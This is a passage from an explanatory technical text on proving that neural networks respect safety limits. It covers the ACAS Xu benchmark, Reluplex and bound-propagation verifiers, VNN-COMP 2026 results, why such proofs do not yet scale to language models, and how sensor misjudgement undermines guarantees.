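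The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to human pilots. The pilot flies, and the software pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, the system carried out 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. This is statistical evidence rather than a proof. If the tests resemble real emergencies, the 3/*p* rule for test driving excludes a failure rate above about 0.18 percent with 95 percent confidence.

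By 2016, more than 600 F-16 fighters had the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these accidents.

The F-35 received the technology in 2019. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of these aircraft, and that its developers have combined it with a system that prevents mid-air collisions. The F-16 was still using the ground-collision system in 2026. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico on March 31.

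## How can a trained network itself be proved to respect a limit?

A guard can come off after training only if the network stays within the limit on its own. To prove that it does, we have to show that no situation in the state class leads to a forbidden output. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, state the task in terms of sets. Let *X* be the region of inputs that belong to the state class, *Y* the set of permitted outputs, and *R*(*X*) the set of all outputs the network produces from inputs in *X*. The network respects the limit if

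*R*(*X*) ⊆ *Y*.

The pair (*X*, *Y*) is an *input-output specification*. The hard part is determining *R*(*X*), because *X* usually contains infinitely many inputs and we cannot test them all.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. An engineer can check every entry in a table, but a network also gives advice for inputs that fall between those entries. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) listed ten properties that the networks should have and tried to prove that they hold.

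Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), which makes 45 networks.

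A network has 300 units in six layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results, and applies ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Property 3 is the rule about an intruder dead ahead. It applies to these inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, or about 3.4° to either side |
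| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | At least 3.10 radians, or within about 2.4° of head-on |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

For every input in this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues applied the property to 42 of the networks. The other three cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" may still be right.

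A mask that removes "clear of conflict" in this region would enforce the same rule. A proof shows that the mask would never have to change the network's advice. If the proof fails, engineers can use the counterexample to see where the network's training went wrong, which a mask would hide.

### A network with two units

The methods are easier to follow on a tiny network with one input *x*, which lies between 0 and 2:

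*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

The claim that *y* ≤ 1 is true because *y* equals *x* until *x* reaches 1, after which both units grow at the same rate and *y* stays at 1.

*Interval bounds* track only the lowest and highest value of each unit. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output *y* must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes values above 1, so it does not prove that the limit holds.

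It doesn't refute the claim either. Liang and colleagues call this the "unknown dilemma". If the computed range extends beyond the permitted set, either the network breaks the rule or the calculation was too crude. Here it was too crude, because intervals don't record that both units receive the same *x*. For *y* to be 2, ReLU(*x*) must be 2, which requires *x* = 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) must be 0, which requires *x* to be at most 1.

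If we split the range at *x* = 1, interval bounds prove the claim for *x* between 0 and 1, where ReLU(*x* − 1) is 0 and so *y* lies between 0 and 1. For *x* between 1 and 2, they still give 0 to 2. But both units have nonnegative inputs there, so we can replace them with *x* and *x* − 1. Then *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1, so the claim holds in this half too.

The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. Once we know which units are on (positive input) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) uses this fact to divide the inputs into flat-sided cells, one for each pattern of on and off units. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, a 91-digit number, but most of them can't occur. A better estimate is the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 300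 units and five inputs, which gives 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion.

The algorithm starts in one cell and moves to its neighbours until it has covered the region, but it can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe cell. On ACAS Xu it found unsafe inputs many times faster than the fastest earlier method of this exact kind, but it took about twice as long to prove that there were none.

### Searching for a violation

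Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for an input in the region that leads to a forbidden output. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. The task is therefore a *satisfiability problem*, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions or showing that none exist.

If all the conditions were linear, the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, would solve the problem quickly. But each ReLU can be either on or off, and the linear conditions differ between the two cases. For a network with 300 ReLUs, a program that separates the cases for every unit in advance may have to solve 2³⁰⁰ linear problems.

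Reluplex puts off the splits and avoids most of them. It represents each unit by two variables, the value before the ReLU and the value after it, and at first it allows them to disagree. It then works as follows:

1. It finds values that meet all the linear conditions.
2. If the two variables of some unit disagree, it changes one of them to fit the other and goes back to repair any linear condition this has broken.
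3. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off.

In the tiny network, the program searches for an *x* with *y* > 1. It might begin by setting *x* to 0, ReLU(*x*) to 1.5 and ReLU(*x* − 1) to 0. This gives *y* = 1.5, but ReLU(0) should be 0. The program can repair this by raising *x* to 1.5. Now ReLU(*x* − 1) should be 0.5, and correcting that lowers *y* to 1. Further repairs fail in the same way, so the program eventually splits on ReLU(*x* − 1). If the unit is off, *y* = *x* and *x* is at most 1. If it is on, *y* = 1. Neither case allows *y* > 1, which proves the claim. The program never has to split on ReLU(*x*), because *x* is never negative.

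Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs, which often shows that a unit must be on or must be off. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the units, the bounds settled the rest. For property 3, Reluplex made 52,080 splits across the 42 networks. Each network has 300 units, and the deepest chain of splits in a network averaged 22.

They also tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. But its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case, a problem the next section covers.

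### Linear bounds and splits

The best tools of 2026 use *linear bound propagation*, which is almost as cheap as interval bounds but remembers how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a unit's input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*. The tool encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any α between 0 and 1.

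In the tiny network, the unit ReLU(*x* − 1) has *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so it lies between α(*x* − 1) and *x*/2. Since ReLU(*x*) is *x* here, *y* is at most *x* − α(*x* − 1). With α = 0, this bound is *x*, which can be as high as 2, and the proof fails. With α = 1, the bound is exactly 1, which proves the claim without any split. The proof's success can thus depend on the slope α, and the tool α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

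Good slopes aren't always enough. Consider a network with three units,

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1) + 2 ReLU(*x* − 2), for *x* between 0 and 3.

Its output rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again, so *y* ≤ 1 still holds, but the best choice of α proves only that *y* ≤ 5/3. The remedy is *branch and bound*. If the bound is too weak, the tool splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part, until it has proved every part or found a violation. Splitting at *x* = 2 is enough here. Below 2, ReLU(*x* − 2) is 0, and α = 1/2 gives *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Above 2, all the units are on, so *y* = *x* − 2, which is at most 1.

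A tool can split either the range of an input or a unit's on and off cases. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks. The parts don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

All these bounds enclose *R*(*X*) from outside, so they can prove that a property holds but not that it fails. Liang and colleagues' method instead computes regions inside *R*(*X*) that the network's outputs are guaranteed to fill. If such a region extends beyond the permitted set, the network violates the property. If the method finds no violation, it reports that the property holds with a certain level of confidence, based on a random sample of inputs, which is useful evidence but not a proof.

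### The benchmark in 2017 and in 2026

Researchers still use the ACAS Xu properties to compare tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that had 116 seconds for each combination of network and property. The competition ran the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them. The table compares their results with those of Reluplex for the networks that Katz and colleagues tested:

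| Property | Requirement | Reluplex, 2017 | The three tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | Holds on all 45 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | Holds on 2, fails on 34 |
| 3 | Intruder dead ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Holds on all 42 | Holds on all 42 |
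| 4 | Intruder dead ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Holds on all 42 | Holds on all 42 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout | Fails |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Fails | Fails |

The remaining four properties held in both years. The verdicts on property 2 differ for one network, possibly because of rounding errors, which the next section also discusses.

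The tools have become far faster. Reluplex took almost eight hours (28,156 seconds) to prove property 3 on the 42 networks. PyRAT took a total of about 51 seconds for the same 42 proofs, not counting start-up, though part of the gain comes from newer hardware. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove property 1 on 41 networks, the most it could complete, while PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the 45. Reluplex found the violation of property 8 after 11 hours, and finding it now takes a second or two.

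A property can fail because the specification is too strict or because the network is faulty. The failures of property 2 were acceptable because the specification was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft was already turning, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real defect, an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

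Katz and colleagues also tested *local robustness*, which requires the advisory to stay the same when the inputs change by at most a small amount δ. They chose five arbitrary points on one network. At three of them the advisory was stable for every δ they tried, up to 0.1. At another it was stable for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05. Such a proof shows that the advisory stays the same near the point, but that advisory could still be wrong.

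These results also depend on the tools being correct. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the reported input, and the competition's organisers did so. A verdict of "holds" is harder to check. One tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, so its developer describes its positive verdicts as highly reliable but not sound. It made no mistakes on ACAS Xu, but the organisers penalised it for two incorrect results on networks that generate images. Even α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had one incorrect result on a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations.

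Vibecheck came second overall in the competition without an incorrect result, although an AI coding assistant wrote it in two months. But a competition is only a test, so a clean record does not prove that a tool is correct. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output a proof for each positive verdict. A small, separate program could then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the tool that produced it.

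### From one decision to a whole flight

Property 3 requires the aircraft to turn when an intruder is dead ahead, but it does not guarantee that the turn will prevent a collision. In the region it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees and moves the aircraft about 22 feet to the side. If both aircraft are at the same height and the intruder is exactly ahead, they may well collide even though the network satisfies the property.

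To prevent this collision, the advice has to come while the intruder is further away, but none of the ten properties requires a turn when a fast intruder approaches head-on from beyond 1,800 feet. Property 3 would also allow a network to switch between left and right at every decision, which would keep the aircraft roughly on course towards the intruder. Of the three conditions for a guarantee, the proof establishes that the output stays inside the permitted set, but not that staying inside it keeps the aircraft safe. The proof also assumes that the five inputs are correct, so it doesn't protect against a wrong measurement.

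Suppose the tiny network drives a simplified cart that can change its speed instantly. The input *x* is the gap between the cart and the drop, and the output *y* is the distance the cart moves in the next step, so the new gap is *x*′ = *x* − *y*. The limit *y* ≤ 1 doesn't keep the cart on the track, because a network that always outputs 1 satisfies it but would send the cart over the edge from a gap of 0.5. To show that the cart stays on the track, we need to prove that every gap between 0 and 2 leads to another gap between 0 and 2.

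If we analyse the network and the motion separately, we know only that *x* lies between 0 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1. The new gap could then be anywhere from −1 to 2, which doesn't rule out a fall. The proof succeeds if we put the network's formula into the equation of motion:

*x*′ = *x* − ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1) = ReLU(*x* − 1).

The new gap therefore lies between 0 and 1. By the same induction as before, the cart never falls, however many steps it takes.

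This is *closed-loop verification*, in which the analysis covers the network together with the system it controls. Proofs of this kind can use an invariant, as the cart's proof does. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, each problem combines a controller, the equations of motion, the safety constraints and a *safety certificate* into a single large network. The certificate is itself a network, and it plays the role of the barrier function from the previous section. For every state within given bounds, the tool has to prove that the states the certificate labels safe satisfy the constraints and that the system never leaves those states. The certificate was valid in six of the 12 problems and failed in the other six. Three tools solved all 12, each in under two minutes. The systems were small, with two to six quantities in the state.

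Another benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, stable in two dimensions. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the distance from the target state that must shrink over time. Two tools solved all 80 cases, proving stability in 68 and finding violations in 12. No other tool proved any. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, which makes the problem easier for the tools. The proofs therefore apply to that network, and they hold for a real drone only as far as the network describes the drone correctly.

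A tool can also apply reachability analysis to the whole loop, alternately computing the network's possible outputs and the states they could lead to. If it over-approximates these sets, the excess can build up from step to step until the result is useless. Vincent and Schwager avoid this by computing the sets exactly. They tested their algorithm on a network that had learned how a pendulum moves, and it took 87 seconds on a laptop to compute both the states the pendulum could reach within 50 steps and the states from which it could have come. The result covers only those 50 steps of the learned model.

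ACAS Xu would be harder to analyse in this way. Both aircraft may turn, so their positions involve sines and cosines. Each advisory also determines which of the 45 networks makes the next decision. If all five advisories could occur within a set of possible states, the analysis has to follow five branches, and after ten such decisions there could be almost ten million. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions. They suggested combining Reluplex with the method of an earlier study of a related aircraft system, which analysed a lookup table together with the aircraft's motion to find regions where no collision can occur.

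## Why do proofs about networks not reach large models?

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers), and the best tools settle most questions about it within seconds. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Faster computers alone will not extend these proofs to such large models, because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with network size, and the bounds that tools rely on get worse as networks get deeper.

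### Verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues compare verification to *3-SAT*, a standard logic puzzle. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", is true. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that a solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

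Any 3-SAT puzzle can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not *c*" becomes 1 − *c*. The clause above becomes

*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* = 1. If all three are 0, *y* = 0. With *n* clauses, the *y* values add up to *n* only if every clause is true. The network can therefore output *n* exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

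The inputs must also be restricted to exactly 0 or 1, since a network accepts values in between. To do this, we can add the output *x* − 2 ReLU(*x* − ½) for each variable and require it to be 0. This output is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula that Katz and colleagues printed doesn't work because it also allows *x* = 0.5, but the error is easy to fix and the theorem still holds.

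A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, so no such verifier can exist unless 3-SAT turns out to be easy. This does not show that the networks people train are hard to verify. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and according to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved them all. Dedicated 3-SAT solvers also solve puzzles of this size easily.

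In practice, the difficulty depends largely on how many units are *unstable*, meaning that their input is positive in some of the situations under study and negative in others. Only unstable units can require a tool to split a proof into cases, and 40 of them can produce 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. A program called ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that it has more unstable units but computes the same function. The two best tools solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94.

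### Bounds loosen with depth

Tools avoid most splits by computing bounds, but errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, and the second layer adds them. The output is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds treat the sum and the difference as independent, so they give −4 to 4.

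The range is now twice as wide as it should be. If a network repeats this pair of layers ten times, the range is 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds avoid the error here because they are written in terms of the inputs, but they add an approximation at every unstable unit.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured the effect in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They compared ordinary linear bounds with a version that used intervals for some intermediate steps. The results agreed almost exactly for networks with two layers of 256 units, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

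Linear bounds need a lot of memory, however. In one test, the weights of a single very wide layer took about 4 gigabytes, but computing the bounds took almost 27. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed but loosened the bounds in deep networks. Another way of sharing the weights kept the bounds identical but saved only 34 to 39 percent of peak memory. When a tool also splits cases, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes it stores for each unit, so sharing the weights helps even less.

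### Attention multiplies uncertain quantities

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. Language models are *transformers*, which also contain *attention* layers. An attention layer multiplies two sets of values, both of which depend on the input, to calculate how much each token should draw on every other token.

Suppose the two values are 1 + *e* and 1 − *e*, where *e* lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 1 − *e*², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval bounds give 0.81 to 1.21, a range 40 times as wide.

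Attention then converts the products into positive weights that add up to 1. A tool that ignores this sum loses more precision. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. The three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but a tool that used only the ranges would allow the second weight to be as large as the first. The paper's method builds the sum into its bounds and keeps the products as exact quadratic formulas where it can.

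### Why the number of parameters misleads

The best evidence of what the tools can do comes from the competition, VNN-COMP 2026, which had 13 tools and 3,618 cases in 30 benchmarks. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,409 cases, or 94 percent. Vibecheck, the tool written by an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,340.

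These totals hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
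| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property covers only altered versions of a single image. In the easiest cases one pixel changes, and changing one of its colour values can affect only 576 of the 3.2 million units in the first layer. The proofs show that the network's answer stays the same under these small alterations to 18 images, which are a tiny part of its possible inputs.

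The vision transformers have only two or three layers and less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet they account for 77 of the 209 cases that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, more than any other benchmark. The comparison with VGG-16 is not quite fair, because the designers of the transformer benchmark removed images that a simple method could already verify. They did the same for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, which are much larger than the transformers, but α,β-CROWN left fewer of those cases unsolved.

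Another tool, ACT, reported that the property holds in all 200 transformer cases. However, the benchmark's designers had also removed the images for which they could find a violation, so a faulty tool that always answers "holds" could get a perfect score. Since ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, its result here is weak evidence.

The traffic-sign classifiers are hard to verify for another reason. Most of their weights are 1 or −1, and their units output only a sign, so a tiny change in the input can make a unit's output jump. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 cases, but no tool proved the property in any of the other nine.

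### What has been proved about language models?

In safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, tools verify a small classifier attached to a language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the classifier, a network with 128 hidden units, sorts the embeddings into two classes. One such classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. The tool must prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

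The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, finding that the property held in 418 and failed in 662. Some failures may involve points in the box that no real sentence produces. The proofs do not cover paraphrases whose embeddings fall outside the box, or the language model that computes the embeddings.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove statements about GPT-2 itself. Researchers often train a second, simpler network to translate a model's internal values into recognisable features, such as "pathogen". A safety auditor who reads these features needs to know that the second network matches the model. Ladner and Althoff replace words in a sentence with synonyms and prove, for each layer, a limit on how much the second network's version can differ from the model's values.

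In the first layer, the difference was typically below 1, but GPT-2's own values can change by about as much when the words change. In later layers, both the proved limit and the largest differences found by a search rose, so a weak verifier can't fully explain the higher limit. Verifiers also do not yet scale to the full model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new set of possible values at each layer, based on the values that altered sentences produce there. Each proof covers one layer, and together the proofs do not cover the whole computation from the sentence to the model's answer.

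Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that two *heads* (separate attention units) in GPT-2's first layer keep attending most to the same token when each number in the embeddings changes by up to 0.0005. Earlier research had identified both heads as detecting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues proved this stability for one head in all 60 sentences they tested, but for the other in only one sentence.

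These changes are too small for the proofs to cover replacing even one word. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. The first-layer results are strict proofs. For statements about several layers or the model's next token, the method estimates one source of error from samples and, for GPT-2, doubles the estimate as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but even a doubled estimate can be too low, so the results are well-tested estimates rather than proofs.

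None of this work shows that a language model will never emit a forbidden text. Such a proof would have to cover every prompt in the state class. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. The alternative is to describe the prompts compactly, for example with a grammar, and reason about the description. This may work for prompts in a fixed format. It is much harder for "every message from a customer who has not confirmed the refund", because customers can write anything. Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input, so the proof would have to follow every possible continuation.

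### Training networks that are easier to verify

One remedy is to train the network to be easier to verify. *Certified training* computes bounds on the network's output over a region around each training example and penalises the worst output the bounds allow. This favours weights that give tight bounds.

One benchmark in the competition uses such networks. Their designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The table shows the results for photographs in ten categories. The last two columns give the share of images that the tool proved to be classified correctly and stably, and the share on which it ran out of time:

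| Network | Largest change to each colour value | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct and stable | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Making a network verifiable lowers its accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95 percent of these images right. Training for larger changes reduced the timeouts but lowered the accuracy much further. The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which network is better. For changes of up to 2/255, the true share of stable, correct answers is between 66.0 and 72.6 percent for the standard network and between 60.3 and 74.6 percent for the wider one.

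Ladner and Althoff used a related method to retrain the network that translates one of GPT-2's middle layers, which cut the proved difference between that network and GPT-2 by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence could be proved to survive a change of wording. Part of the cause may be GPT-2 itself, which changed its next token in 21 percent of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

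*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against the seemingly simpler approach of limiting how strongly the whole network can react to any change in its input. The layers' limits multiply, so if each of 12 layers can at most double a change, the guaranteed limit for the whole network is a factor of 4,096, even if no input ever comes close to it. A strict limit also prevents attention from concentrating sharply on one token, and the model needs that concentration for exact, step-by-step procedures.

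### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Adding the 1 first gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while subtracting 2⁵³ first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

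Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their proofs still apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues found that all the verifiers they tested were unsound for networks as deployed. If the order of operations is fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same order and include the rounding in its bounds. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

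Rounding caused trouble for the competition too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by a small tolerance. If a network's output must not exceed 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995, one tool could prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct.

In 2026, the organisers tightened the rule. The input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the limit, the counterexample counts, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of breaking the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against the others. This makes the scoring consistent, but the organisers' own computation also rounds, so the results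 in the closest cases may still depend on the software.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. Checkable proofs, or *proof certificates*, would guard against these, and they are a long-term goal of the competition. For the network *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) from the previous section, the certificate for *y* ≤ 1 would list two cases, one with the second unit off and one with it on. For each case, it would show how to combine its conditions with *y* > 1 to get a contradiction such as 1 > 1. A program checking the certificate would need only basic arithmetic, which it can do without rounding.

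A certificate may need an entry for every case the verifier considered. For Reluplex's proof of property 3 of ACAS Xu, that would mean tens of thousands of entries, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially. Certificates also would not make a hard proof easier to find, or make the network in the proof match the deployed one more closely.

### What happens when the weights change?

A proof about a network uses the exact values of its weights. Suppose further training changes the small network to *y* = ReLU(*x*) − 0.99 ReLU(*x* − 1). At *x* = 2 the output is now 1.01, which breaks the limit of 1. The old proof is still correct for the old weights, but those are no longer in use.

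The verifier therefore has to run again after each update. This takes little time for ACAS Xu, but a proof that takes days to compute would take days again after every round of training. A tool can also prove a property for a range of weights. If the weight of 0.99 could be anything from 0.98 to 1.02, the output for inputs between 0 and 2 would never exceed 1.02, so a slightly weaker limit would still hold after small updates. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of one tool, NNV, can handle changes to the weights. But uncertain weights cause the same difficulty as attention, because the tool has to multiply one uncertain value by another.

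A proof about a guard avoids this problem because it holds for any output the policy might produce. Engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof, as long as the guard, the specification and the world model stay the same.

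## What happens to the guarantee when the state is misjudged?

The cart has two free cells and a speed of 1, but its camera system reports three free cells. The table permits speed 2 for three cells, and the policy picks it. The cart reaches the edge at speed 2, can slow only to 1, and falls. The table is correct, but the one-cell error made the guard use the wrong row.

Underestimating the distance is harmless here, because the table never permits a higher speed for a shorter distance. At worst, the cart drives more slowly than it needs to. If a sensor is never wrong by more than one cell, the guard can subtract one from every reading and keep its guarantee. Reachability analysis uses error limits in the same way. But a neural network that estimates distance from a camera image has no such limit, and may be five cells off on one image after being right on ten thousand others.

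### Why the classifier is hard to verify

A proof about a network needs an exact description of its inputs, such as the five ranges for "intruder dead ahead" in ACAS Xu. For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, the description would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody can write such a description. Even a small image of 240 by 320 pixels consists of 230,400 colour values, and the same pedestrian produces different values in different clothes or light. If someone had the description, they could use it instead of the network. Proofs of local robustness don't solve this problem, because each covers only slightly altered versions of one image.

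Engineers can measure how often a classifier errs, but the measured rate applies only to the test conditions. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two kinds of change. A new policy may take the system to different places from those in the test data, which changes the mix of states even if each place looks the same as before. Or the error rate within a state may change, for instance because snow covers the road markings.

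*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three driverless taxis run by Waymo entered an active closure on US Route 101 in California on November 5, 2026. Waymo had already reported more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. These reports don't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on anyway. The state's regulator has barred the cars from freeways until Waymo proves that they can reliably detect construction zones and respond to them, which covers both possibilities.

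### Conformal prediction

A classifier that sometimes errs can name several possible states instead of one. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for deciding how many it has to name so that the true state is among them with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. For the cart, a common version works as follows:

1. The engineer sets aside some images with known distances, say 99, that played no part in training. These are the *calibration* images.
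2. For each one, the engineer takes the probability that the network gave to the true distance and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the network considered the truth unlikely.
3. The engineer sorts the scores and picks the 95th smallest as the cutoff. With *n* images and an accepted error rate α, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the cutoff is 0.85.
4. For a new image, the predicted set contains every distance with a score of at most 0.85, which means every distance to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15.

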